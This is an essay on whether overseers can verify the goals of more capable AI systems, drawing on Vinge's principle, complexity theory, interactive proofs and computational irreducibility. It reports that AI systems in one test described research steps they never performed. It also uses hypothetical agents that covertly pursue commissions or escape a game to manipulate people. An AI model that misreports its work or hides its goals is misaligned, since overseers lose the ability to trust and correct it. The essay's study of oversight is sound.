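# Can a weaker agent verify the goals of a stronger one? Vingean unpredictability and interactive proofs

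## The question and the concepts it needs

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend. One problem in alignment is whether people or models can establish what an AI system is trying to do when it is more capable than they are. Writers on the theory of agents hold that a reasoner usually can't foresee the exact choices of a better reasoner, and some people conclude that the better reasoner's aims can't be checked either. But complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems need, has theorems in which a weak checker catches the false claims of a far stronger party that it has no reason to trust.

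AI systems already outperform most of the people who would check them on some tasks. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 language models medical papers with planted methodological errors. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96 per cent of the errors, compared with about 27 per cent for 607 human reviewers in 2008. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews of 124 scholarly papers with reviews by well-paid experts. The AI reviews' rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the experts' rate.

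Both results are new, and neither has been peer reviewed. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that nobody had told the 2008 reviewers to list every error, so many may have stopped at the first fatal one, and that two other AI models graded the new reviews against a fixed key. In the Harvard study, three former journal editors favoured the AI review 87 per cent of the time, but they saw only ten pairs, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, thinks the paper overclaims. But in a Carnegie Mellon test of open-ended research, described by Inc. Russia, nine leading systems worked on 15 open problems, and none of the 135 resulting papers met all the requirements. "More capable" therefore has to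 mean more capable at a particular task.

### Prediction and verification

Suppose a company hands its business travel to an AI agent that reads staff calendars, searches for flights and books them. A manager deciding whether to let it use the company card unsupervised might want to know any of four things.

She might want to predict an action, such as which flight the agent will book for Tuesday's trip. To do that, she would have to search the fares and connections about as well as the agent does. Or she might want to predict an outcome, such as her colleague being in Lisbon before nine on Wednesday. That is often easier, and it gets easier as the agent gets better at its job. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an observer who is unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what its actions will achieve. The entry rejects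 the idea that people can know nothing about agents smarter than themselves.

She might instead want to check one output. Once she has the itinerary, and before anyone pays for it, she can look up whether the flights exist, whether the first lands in time for the second, and what the trip costs. She doesn't need to have predicted the itinerary or to know how the agent found it.

The fourth thing, verifying a property of the whole system, is much more demanding. She might want to be sure that, whatever the calendar and fares, the agent will never pick a more expensive flight because the airline pays a commission. That claim covers cases nobody has seen yet. A thousand itineraries that show no such bias are some evidence for it, but the agent could still behave badly on the next one.

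Predicting means stating in advance what will happen, while verifying means establishing that a claim is true, up to some stated chance of error. You can do either without the other. If the bank enforces a 500-euro limit on the card, the manager can verify that the agent will never spend more than that on it, even with no idea what the agent will buy. It is much harder to say whether anything as convenient as a card limit exists for claims about goals.

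### Three ways of being weaker

A checker can fall short of the system it checks in computing time, in knowledge, or in skill at finding good plans. People tend to call all of these "less intelligent", but what a checker can still do depends on which of them apply.

A reader's comment under Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes a checker who lacks only time. Someone with a pencil and enough patience could work through every computation of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, and arrive at its exact moves. The commenter therefore doubts that the program is better at chess than people are, rather than just faster. In practice, the hand calculation would take far too long to be useful.

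Missing knowledge is a worse problem than missing time. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of somebody in the 11th century looking at the blueprint of a 21st-century air conditioner. Even if told its purpose beforehand, that person might not recognise the design as a way to cool a room, because it relies on physical facts they don't know. Another year with the blueprint would probably not help much.

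A checker may also know all the rules but not think of the move. A club chess player may never consider giving up her queen, yet may follow the line to the end and agree that it wins once a grandmaster shows it to her. The gap here is in search, and it can shrink a great deal once the checker sees the plan.

Complexity theorists mostly model a shortage of computing time by strictly limiting the checker's steps and giving the other party a huge or unlimited number. A lack of planning skill is partly a shortage of time too, since a poor planner with unlimited time could try every plan. More time doesn't make up for missing knowledge, because a checker who doesn't know which compounds are toxic has to test them in a laboratory or rely on someone who can.

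An unpredictable agent also isn't necessarily stronger. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that is less competent than a human overall but still surprises people, because it searches among options that humans handle badly.

### Policies, goals and specifications

An agent's policy is the rule that determines its output for every input it could receive. The travel agent's policy could be written as an enormous table that lists a booking for every possible combination of calendar and fares. A property is behavioural if this table alone determines whether the agent has it. An example is "never books a flight with three changes".

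A goal is what a system steers towards when circumstances change. Choosing the next cheapest flight when the cheapest sells out suggests that the agent is after low prices, while switching airlines on the day the commissions change suggests a different goal. A goal claim is a statement about what a system pursues, such as that it never seeks commissions.

A specification states precisely what counts as acceptable. For a flight booking, it might require that the flight land before nine, cost under 300 euros and involve at most one change. Somebody has to write the specification, and they may leave things out. Here, the agent could always pick the flight with the highest commission among those that meet the requirements, and every itinerary would still pass.

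In an old-fashioned booking program, the manager could ask an engineer to show her the line that tells it to minimise the price, but a trained neural network has no such line. It consists of a very large number of numerical weights. A training procedure sets them by repeatedly running the network on examples, scoring its outputs, and shifting the weights slightly towards higher scores. Engineers choose the examples and the scoring rule, but they don't write the weights, and the score doesn't determine what the network will pursue outside those examples. If one airline had the cheapest flight in every training example, a network that aims for low prices and one that aims to book that airline would get identical scores, and nobody would see the difference until that airline was no longer the cheapest.

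That much follows from how training works. Arbital makes a more speculative claim, that strong enough optimisation over components able to represent large programs may produce agent-like processes inside a system. Its precedent is natural selection, which worked on strings of DNA and produced humans. Selection favoured genes that left copies of themselves, but humans want things like food and company, and often use contraception. The precedent is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how often training produces such processes or what they would aim at.

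### Finding an answer and checking it

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the input gets longer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs on an input of length *n* is at most a constant times some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A computer can check a list of 60 names for duplicates by comparing every pair, which takes 1,770 comparisons. The crudest way to check whether some selection from 60 invoices adds up to exactly a given sum is to try all 2⁶⁰ selections, which takes about 36 years at a billion per second. The class P contains the problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves, and "feasible" in this theory usually means solvable in polynomial time.

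The class NP contains the problems where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Sudoku is the usual example. Solving a hard grid can take a person all evening, and solving grids much larger than nine by nine can be infeasible for a computer, but anyone can check a filled-in grid against the rows, columns, boxes and printed clues. A problem *L* is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker *V* such that *x* is a yes-case of *L* exactly when some short string *y* makes *V*(*x*, *y*) accept. In Sudoku, *x* is the puzzle and *y* is the filled-in grid. The P versus NP problem asks whether finding a solution is harder than checking one in general. Most researchers expect that it is, but nobody has proved it.

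However, even a short, valid proof is of little use to a checker who can't follow it. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* reports that after OpenAI published hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results in October 2026, mathematicians complained that the company had turned them into an unpaid checking team. It adds that the texts are so hard to follow that checking them in detail may take years.

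In coNP, false claims have short refutations. For example, one correctly filled-in grid refutes the claim that a certain large Sudoku has no solution. If the claim is true, there is nothing comparable to show, and nobody knows a way to give short proofs of all such claims. The claim that an agent never does a certain thing has the same structure if the agent is a program that runs in polynomial time and its inputs have a fixed maximum length. A single input that makes the agent do it refutes the claim, which is true only if the agent avoids that behavior on every input.

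PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game where two players take turns naming cities from a list. A table shows which cities may follow which, nobody may repeat a city, and a player who cannot move loses. The first player can force a win if she has a first move such that, for every reply, she has a second move such that, for every reply, and so on until the game ends. A computer can check this while storing only the line of play it is exploring, so it needs little memory. But the number of lines can be astronomical, and so can the length of a full written strategy that answers everything the opponent might do. P lies inside both NP and coNP, which both lie inside PSPACE.

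A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly, however much time and memory the program has. The standard example is the problem of telling whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, unresolved for almost three centuries, is false. Undecidability applies to the problem over all programs, though, and for many individual programs the answer is easy to find.

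### Provers, verifiers and oracles

The party that argues for a claim is the prover, and the weaker party that accepts or rejects it is the verifier. With Sudoku, the prover sends one message, the filled-in grid, and the verifier checks it. In an interactive proof, the verifier also asks questions, chosen partly at random. This adds a great deal of power, because a polynomial-time verifier questioning a single prover can check answers to every problem in PSPACE, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE.

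A small example shows what the random questions do. A colour-blind woman holds two balls that look the same to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks whether she swapped. If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is one in 1,048,576. If he does get all 20 right, she has very strong evidence that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

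Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, as the friend can when the colours differ. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does within the stated assumptions. This game assumes that the friend can't see behind the verifier's back. If a mirror on the wall lets him see, the game is no longer sound, even though the conversation sounds the same.

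Computer scientists define soundness for a prover that may cheat, and current AI systems give some reason to want that. Inc. Russia reports that about 114 of the 135 papers in the Carnegie Mellon test failed a check of scientific integrity, and that in most of them the systems had described steps they never carried out. The judge was also an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, and human scientists agreed with it on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

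An oracle is a source of answers that anyone can question but whose workings nobody has as code. One example is a laboratory that tests whether a compound is toxic and answers yes or no. Another is a person who judges which of two summaries is more helpful. The verifier can ask her as many questions as she is willing to answer, but it can't write out the rule behind her answers. Some of the most powerful proof techniques need that rule as an explicit formula, so they can fail when part of the claim depends on human judgement.

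### The argument

In the first line of the three-line pessimistic argument, "predict" could mean foreseeing actions or outcomes. In the second, "verify" could mean checking one output or establishing a property of the whole system.

1. We cannot predict what a more capable system will do.
2. So we cannot verify what it is trying to do.
3. So we cannot trust it.

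## What can be predicted about a more capable agent

The claim that nobody can predict what a more capable system will do has its roots in science fiction. In 1966, *Analog* published "Bookworm, Run!" by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, about a chimpanzee that surgeons have made as intelligent as a human, according to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*. The obvious sequel was about the first human with amplified intelligence, but Vinge never wrote it. In an account quoted in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, he says he tried something similar and the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else."

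Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He later applied the same idea to the real future. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, and wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate that far had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

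### Vinge's law and related ideas

Under Vinge's law, as worded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, fictional characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author who really knew what a much smarter character would think would have to be that smart too. Authors can cheat a little by planting the solution to a problem several chapters early, choosing only puzzles that the character can solve, or decreeing that a clever-sounding plan works. Arbital cites the novelist Larry Niven's remark that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. So it is easier to write a character who thinks faster than the author than one who thinks better.

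According to Vinge's principle, a real agent that builds or approves a more capable one must usually do so without knowing the other's exact future actions. This follows from a more general claim, which Arbital also calls Vinge's principle, that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play.

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a more capable agent's actions but fairly sure of their results. As an observer grows more confident in a chess program's strength, she becomes less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win.

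An agent is cognitively uncontainable for an observer if she can't imagine everything it might do. Arbital's example is a novice facing a top chess program. She can't imagine all of its plans on the board, but she can easily contain it in the wider world because she knows it won't knock over the board. In the strong form, the agent also uses facts the observer doesn't have, so, like the 11th-century reader of the air-conditioner blueprint, she couldn't recognise its plan as a good one even if she saw it in advance.

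### The copying argument

The usual argument for the general claim is about chess. Its steps are:

1. Suppose you could name the move that Deep Blue would make in any position.
2. Then you could make that move yourself whenever the position came up in your own games.
3. Anyone who makes Deep Blue's move in every position plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. So you would play as well as Deep Blue.
5. You don't, so there are positions in which you can't name its move.

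Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents a proof by contradiction with the same structure, but about decisions in general:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.
2. Then she could make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. So she would be as smart as something that is, by definition, smarter than she is.
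5. That is a contradiction, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

I think it's easy to read too much into these conclusions. Both arguments start by supposing that someone predicts every decision correctly, so they rule out only a perfect record and leave open how often a weaker predictor will be wrong. If Deep Blue's king is in check and there is only one legal reply, a child who knows the rules can predict it. Someone could predict 39 of Deep Blue's 40 moves in a game and still be a much worse player, because the move she gets wrong may lose her the game. Yampolskiy limits his claim to predicting "precisely and consistently", and says that predictions can still do better than chance.

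### Where exact prediction is possible

The copying argument depends on the other player being better than you, which is impossible in some games. Most adults who have played a little tic-tac-toe know how never to lose, so even a superintelligence could only draw against them. According to the question-and-answer page *What is Vinge's principle?*, a domain is rich enough for the principle to apply if people are still discovering better strategies in it, which is true of chess.

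Arbital points out that even tic-tac-toe is only simple if the agent is confined to the board. An agent that could make its transistors work as a radio might get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player, and no table of tic-tac-toe positions includes those options. To know whether you can contain an agent, you need to know what it can affect as well as the rules of the game it is supposed to be playing.

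A prediction also has to arrive in time, which rules out working through Deep Blue's program with a pencil. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human's that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than speed. A person could in principle retrace the thoughts of a weakly superhuman mind, but if it ran a million times faster than hers, an hour of its thinking would take her about 114 years. To illustrate the strong kind, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. A person with a pencil could still carry out the steps of a strongly superhuman program, but she might not understand why they led to a good decision.

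The prediction must be on time and come from unaided thought. If you run the same chess program on a second computer, with the same settings and no randomness, you can predict every move and play as well as the original by copying them, but that doesn't make you a great chess player. There is no contradiction, because the skill belongs to you and the computer together. Predicting this way may take as much computation as the original did unless there is a shortcut, and computationally irreducible processes have no substantial shortcut.

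The argument also assumes that if you know what to do, you can do it. That's true in chess, where anybody can move a piece. But you can predict which lane a sprinter will run in without being able to keep up with her. The copying argument therefore covers only the choice of an action, not the strength, speed or money needed to carry it out.

A prediction can also give each legal move a probability instead of naming one move. If there are 20 legal moves, you can give each a 5 per cent chance. This forecast is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 5 per cent chance happen 5 per cent of the time, but it gives little information about which move will be played. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) describes a more informative model, in which each move's probability depends on how highly strong chess programs rate it. The model therefore also relies on a machine's help.

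Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make "100% safe AI" impossible, although he thinks people can still make AI safer because some predictions remain possible. But his proof shows only that a human predictor will fail to predict some decisions. He would need another argument to show that those decisions might be unsafe.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

You can expect a strong player to win even if you can't predict her moves. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, compares Kasparov with "Mr. G", a grandmaster who isn't in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their moves apart. If asked to predict either man's move, he would guess whatever looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. But he expects Kasparov to win when they play each other, and that belief could turn out to be false.

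Chess ratings quantify beliefs like this. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points below her opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as half. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a chess dialogue by Yudkowsky, a man claims to have a 40 per cent chance against an International Master. A young woman points out that he would need a rating of 2330 to have that chance against a player rated 2400. The formula agrees, giving an expected score of 0.40 for a gap of 70 points. The calculation uses only the players' past results and doesn't require predicting either player's moves.

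Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At each turn of a game against Deep Blue, you assign a probability to every legal move Deep Blue might make. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. In any given position, your forecast for RandomBlue's next move is the same as for Deep Blue's, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

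*Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008) contains an earlier version of this thought experiment, with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue. A commenter objected that the random player would make dreadful moves only if the predictor had given them too much probability. That objection would hold only if the predictor could recognise every dreadful move. A weak player can't always tell a blunder from a brilliant sacrifice, so she has to leave some probability on both. If she leaves 2 per cent per turn on blunders, the random player will make at least one in about 55 per cent of 40-move games.

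The difference is easier to calculate in a toy game of ten turns. At each turn the player chooses A or B, only one of which is correct, and a single mistake loses the game. You can't tell which is correct, so you give each move 50 per cent. An expert who sees the correct move every time always wins. A player who picks each move at random using your probabilities wins only if she picks correctly ten times in a row, which has a chance of (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024.

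| | Your forecast for each turn | Chance of choosing correctly each turn | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | A 50%, B 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Player drawing from your forecast | A 50%, B 50% | 50% | about 0.1% |

Suppose an expert and a coin-tosser each choose between moves A and B, and an observer thinks either move is equally likely to be the correct one. The observer gives both players a 1/2 probability of choosing A, but gives the expert a probability of 1 of choosing the correct move and the coin-tosser 1/2. The result depends on whether the player chooses the correct move, so the observer can't work out its probability from the probabilities of A and B alone, without using what they know about the player. This is what Arbital means when it writes that beliefs about consequences aren't fully contained in the probabilities an observer gives to actions.

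Arbital attributes the gap to a lack of "logical omniscience", the ability to see everything that follows from what you already know. Chess has no hidden information, so with unlimited computing power you could work out the best move in every position. You would then assign the correct move in the toy game a probability of 100 per cent, and a player who picked moves at random according to your forecast would also win every time. Another commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* suggested treating the stronger player as having private information, like a card player who has seen your hand. The arithmetic of the toy game is the same under both explanations.

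A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball also follows an unpredictable path and ends up in the hole, and asked whether gravity was a genius too. I think another reader correctly explained the difference. You can calculate that the ball will reach the bottom from the probability of each bounce, but you can't calculate that Kasparov will win from only the probability you would give each of his moves. You also need to know that he is trying to win and is good at chess.

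How sure you can be of the outcome depends on the agent's skill. In the toy game, a player who finds the correct move 99 per cent of the time wins about 90 per cent of games, but one who finds it 90 per cent of the time wins only about 35 per cent. You can estimate this skill from results. Suppose your opponent is equally likely to be an expert or a coin-tosser. If she survives five turns, the odds are 32 to 1 that she is the expert. You can infer this even though you can't tell whether any of her moves was good until you see that she hasn't lost.

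Greater ability doesn't always make the outcome certain. Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov by only 3.5 points to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*. AI Impacts notes that in chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow into large ones, a little uncertainty about the starting state makes some reliable predictions impossible for any intelligence. An agent that needs such predictions to succeed may do little better than a person.

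### Why a surprising move is bad news

Suppose you are playing Deep Blue and think its best move is to take your bishop, which would give it a 60 per cent chance of winning. You think a certain quiet pawn move would give it only 30 per cent, but it plays the pawn move. Deep Blue chooses the move it rates highest, so it must have rated the pawn move above every other move, including taking the bishop, even though the pawn move looks like a mistake by your estimates.

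The pawn move is probably much stronger than you thought, and your position worse. You may have overrated the capture, which would be good news for you, but that alone wouldn't explain why your opponent preferred the pawn move to all the other moves too. If RandomBlue had played it, you could have kept your estimate of 30 per cent, because the move would have been picked at random and you had good reason to think it was weak.

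So how you should interpret a surprise depends on what you already believe about the player. Another commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* noted that someone who picks moves at random will also surprise you, and that each surprise should make you more confident of winning. Whether a surprise is bad news also depends on whether the two of you want opposite things. If a friend driving you to the airport takes an unexpected turn, she has probably found a way round the traffic.

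### Strategies and final goals

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* describes a passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn, but he is confident of arriving because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and can plan a route. A commenter replied that this isn't strange. You can predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20°C without predicting when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. In both cases you know the target in advance, which you can't take for granted with an AI system.

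You can sometimes predict an agent's instrumental strategies without knowing its final goal. A final goal is something the agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental strategy is a means to it. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine and recognise metal pipes that hold their shape and superconducting cables that carry electricity efficiently. They can infer that intelligent designers built the machine to harvest and distribute energy, without knowing what the energy is for. This is possible because the same strategies are useful for many different goals, which is called instrumental convergence.

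When agents with different final goals need the same things, those goals are harder to identify. A travel agent that wants the cheapest flights and one that wants the highest commissions both need the staff calendars, an up-to-date list of fares and a working company card. You could confidently predict that either would report an expired card, so the report wouldn't help you tell which one you have.

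Yampolskiy goes further, claiming that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, which reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. The alien machine doesn't support a claim that strong. An agent whose only goal is to book one flight by Tuesday would gain very little from becoming much more intelligent first.

Yampolskiy also quotes writers who think we can predict quite a lot about superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected it to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought economic rationality would make some behaviour of competing agents predictable. Michael Nielsen proposed working by exclusion, starting with whatever the laws of physics rule out. These predictions are very broad and don't require guessing an agent's next action.

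Hal Finney defended broad predictions about superhuman minds in a mailing-list debate on Vinge's ideas, in which Vinge also took part (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). People sometimes say that humans will understand such minds no better than insects understand humans. Finney replied that insects do rather well, because they predict the few things about us that matter to them, at their own level of detail. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and cockroaches and lice have lived off humans for a very long time.

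I think Finney is right that crude predictions can be useful, but his examples also show how such predictions fail. A cockroach that runs from footsteps will escape a shoe, but nothing in its behaviour prepares it for insecticide, which relies on chemistry it cannot know about. Vinge's claim in the debate was fairly modest. He wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", which is compatible with people predicting some of what such an intelligence does.

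## Computational irreducibility and other formal limits on prediction

The copying argument depends on a difference in skill. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, describes an obstacle to prediction that remains even when the system has no intelligence and the observer knows every rule it follows. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome substantially faster than by running it step by step. Finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as carrying out all million steps.

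### Rule 30 and Rule 110

Wolfram studied this in cellular automata. The simplest kind, an elementary cellular automaton, is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. All the cells change together at each step, and a cell's new value depends only on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. A rule's number, written in binary, lists its eight answers. Thirty is 00011110, which gives Rule 30:

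| Old values (left, centre, right) | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From a single 1, the first four steps are:

```
start     000010000
step 1    000111000
step 2    001100100
step 3    011011110
step 4    110010001
```

The middle cell is 0 at step 2, for example, because it and both its neighbours were 1 at step 1. If you carry on, the pattern looks random.

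Under Rule 128, by contrast, a cell is 1 only if it and both neighbours were 1 at the previous step, so a solid block of 1s loses a cell at each end every step. A block of 1,001 cells will have 201 left after 400 steps. You can work that out with one multiplication and one subtraction, the kind of shortcut that an irreducible process doesn't have.

Wolfram hypothesised from numerical experiments that most automata with complicated behaviour are irreducible. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible. Rule 110 has been proved universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Some questions about it are therefore undecidable, such as whether a given starting row will ever reach a resting state.

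These undecidable questions are about an unlimited future. Anyone can find the state of Rule 110 after a million steps by running it, and irreducibility is a claim about how much computation that takes. Universality doesn't make every starting row hard to predict, because a row of 0s under Rule 110 stays a row of 0s. Israeli and Goldenfeld admit in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) that Wolfram's definition is somewhat loose, and they treat "irreducible" and "undecidable" as equivalent for lack of a better choice. They also found that Rule 110 stops producing many patterns after its first few steps, so a program can save some work by ignoring them. Wolfram calls small savings like these "superficial reducibility", but there is no precise line between a superficial shortcut and a real one.

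### Sequences built to defeat a predictor

The diagonal argument shows that no single program can predict every sequence a computer can generate. Suppose a predictor is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and always stops with a guess at the next one. You can build a sequence that defeats it by asking for its first guess, writing down the opposite, showing it that bit, and repeating the process. A computer can do this forever, and the predictor will be wrong every time.

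For example, suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie, and each bit of the sequence is the opposite of its guess. It first guesses 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0. The bits are now tied, so it guesses 0 and the next bit is 1. The sequence is 101010…, which can be predicted perfectly by alternating between 1 and 0. So a sequence that defeats one predictor may be very easy for another.

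Guessing at random doesn't help the predictor much. Shane Legg explains in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that the program that builds the sequence can estimate the predictor's probabilities and always choose the less likely bit. The predictor will then do no better than chance, apart from a small error in the estimates.

The argument applies to every predictor, so even a superintelligent one would fail on some sequence. Building that sequence, though, takes enough computing time to run the predictor. An AI system with far more time than its overseer could work out what the overseer expects and do something else, and the overseer couldn't do the same to the system. But the argument gives no reason to think the system would do this. For example, a travel agent that wants cheap flights won't book an expensive one just because the manager correctly guessed it would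 choose the cheap one.

Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used the diagonal argument to show how long a general predictor's program has to be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Legg's proof goes like this:

1. Suppose a predictor *p* learns every sequence with complexity up to *n*.
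2. By the diagonal argument, there is a sequence that *p* gets wrong at every step.
3. A program can print that sequence by running *p* and flipping each guess, so the sequence's complexity is at most *K*(*p*) + *c*, where *K*(*p*) is the length of the shortest program for *p* and *c* is a fixed constant.
4. Since *p* doesn't learn the sequence, the sequence's complexity must be more than *n*.
5. So *K*(*p*) is more than *n* − *c*.

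No short, all-purpose method of prediction exists, even with unlimited time and data. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough.

"Complexity" here means program length, which is different from intelligence. A predictor that always guesses 0 takes one line of code, but it learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, even if a billion patternless bits come first. The theorem also concerns learning every sequence up to a certain complexity, whereas an overseer may have only one system to predict.

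The sequences that require a long predictor are also very slow to compute. Legg proved that one short predictor with unlimited time can learn every sequence whose *n*th bit, apart from some early exceptions, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. By the 100th bit this allows about 10³⁰ steps, far more than a real computer would use. But the predictor is useless in practice, because to guess the 101st bit it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total.

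Human overseers are usually short of time. Legg notes that his proof also works if you measure computing time per bit instead of program length, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. A predictor that learns every sequence that programs can generate in a given time per bit must use about that much time per bit. A predictor with less time will fail on some of those sequences, although it may do well on the system its user cares about.

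Legg also showed that above some value of *n*, which he puts at around 1,000, a consistent formal system can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*, even if it does. If the system could, a short program could search for such a proof and print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but a predictor this powerful has no short description. Legg concludes that this limits the mathematical analysis of intelligent systems in general. But his proof covers only one very broad property, and other properties of complex programs can be easy to prove. For example, a ten-million-line program never prints a 1 if none of its lines can print anything.

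### Predictable summaries of unpredictable systems

Wolfram suggested that irreducibility explains why physicists find complex systems so hard to model. Israeli and Goldenfeld replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that this assumes physicists need to predict every detail. Someone who wants to know the pressure of a gas doesn't need to know where each molecule is.

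They tested the idea by trying to coarse-grain all 256 elementary rules. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and looked for a summary that replaces each block with a single symbol and loses some information. They also needed a new rule for the symbols. If *f* is the original rule, *P* the summary and *g* the new rule, they required that

*P*(*f*ᴺ(*a*)) = *g*(*P*(*a*))

for every starting row *a*. In other words, running the original automaton for *N* steps and then summarising must give exactly the same result as summarising first and running the new automaton for one step.

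Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a 1 is a car and a 0 is empty road. A car moves right if the cell ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and recorded only whether each pair held no cars, one car or two. The resulting three-symbol automaton reproduces the traffic jams without tracking individual cars.

Rule 146 looks random, but if you group its cells in threes and write a 1 only for blocks of three 1s, the result follows the simpler Rule 128. You can therefore predict the way large solid blocks of 1s shrink, even if you can't predict the small-scale pattern around them.

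The physicists found summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions you get by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. The physicists didn't know whether these rules have no summary or their computing power was too limited to find one, but in the 2006 paper they suspected the latter. The number of possible summaries grows very fast with block size.

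The 240 rules aren't necessarily predictable, because the summary can be nearly as complicated as the original. For Rule 110, one summary only reduces the 64 possible states of a six-cell block to 63.

Rule 110 was also the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible. They found a completely predictable summary of it, which records whether each block of five cells is 01010, but they acknowledge that this summary is trivial. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so no block matches after the first step.

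Israeli and Goldenfeld's better example was a universal automaton with 14 states per cell, designed by Albert and Culik, who had left part of its rule open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps in a certain way, they found a summary with four symbols that never change. The summary tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else. The full automaton can still carry out any computation, so some questions about its details remain undecidable.

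A system can therefore be irreducible in detail and still have a predictable summary. The experiments don't show how often that happens outside cellular automata, which apply the same tiny rule to every cell in the row.

### Irreducibility in arguments about AI safety

Several writers have used irreducibility to draw conclusions about AI. Yampolskiy lists it beside proven impossibility results and says it means people can't predict complex programs without running them. He treats this as settled, though Wolfram only conjectured it about most complicated automata. But he also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's work as evidence that some prediction is possible.

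In November 2024, Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed AI risk for more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, and irreducibility was one of the topics. According to the description of the episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity, partly because it could develop goals that differ from ours, while Wolfram questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour Yudkowsky fears.

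Irreducibility can't settle that disagreement. Most people can't predict a strong chess program's next move or a distant row of Rule 30 without a computer, but only the chess program has a goal, which is to win.

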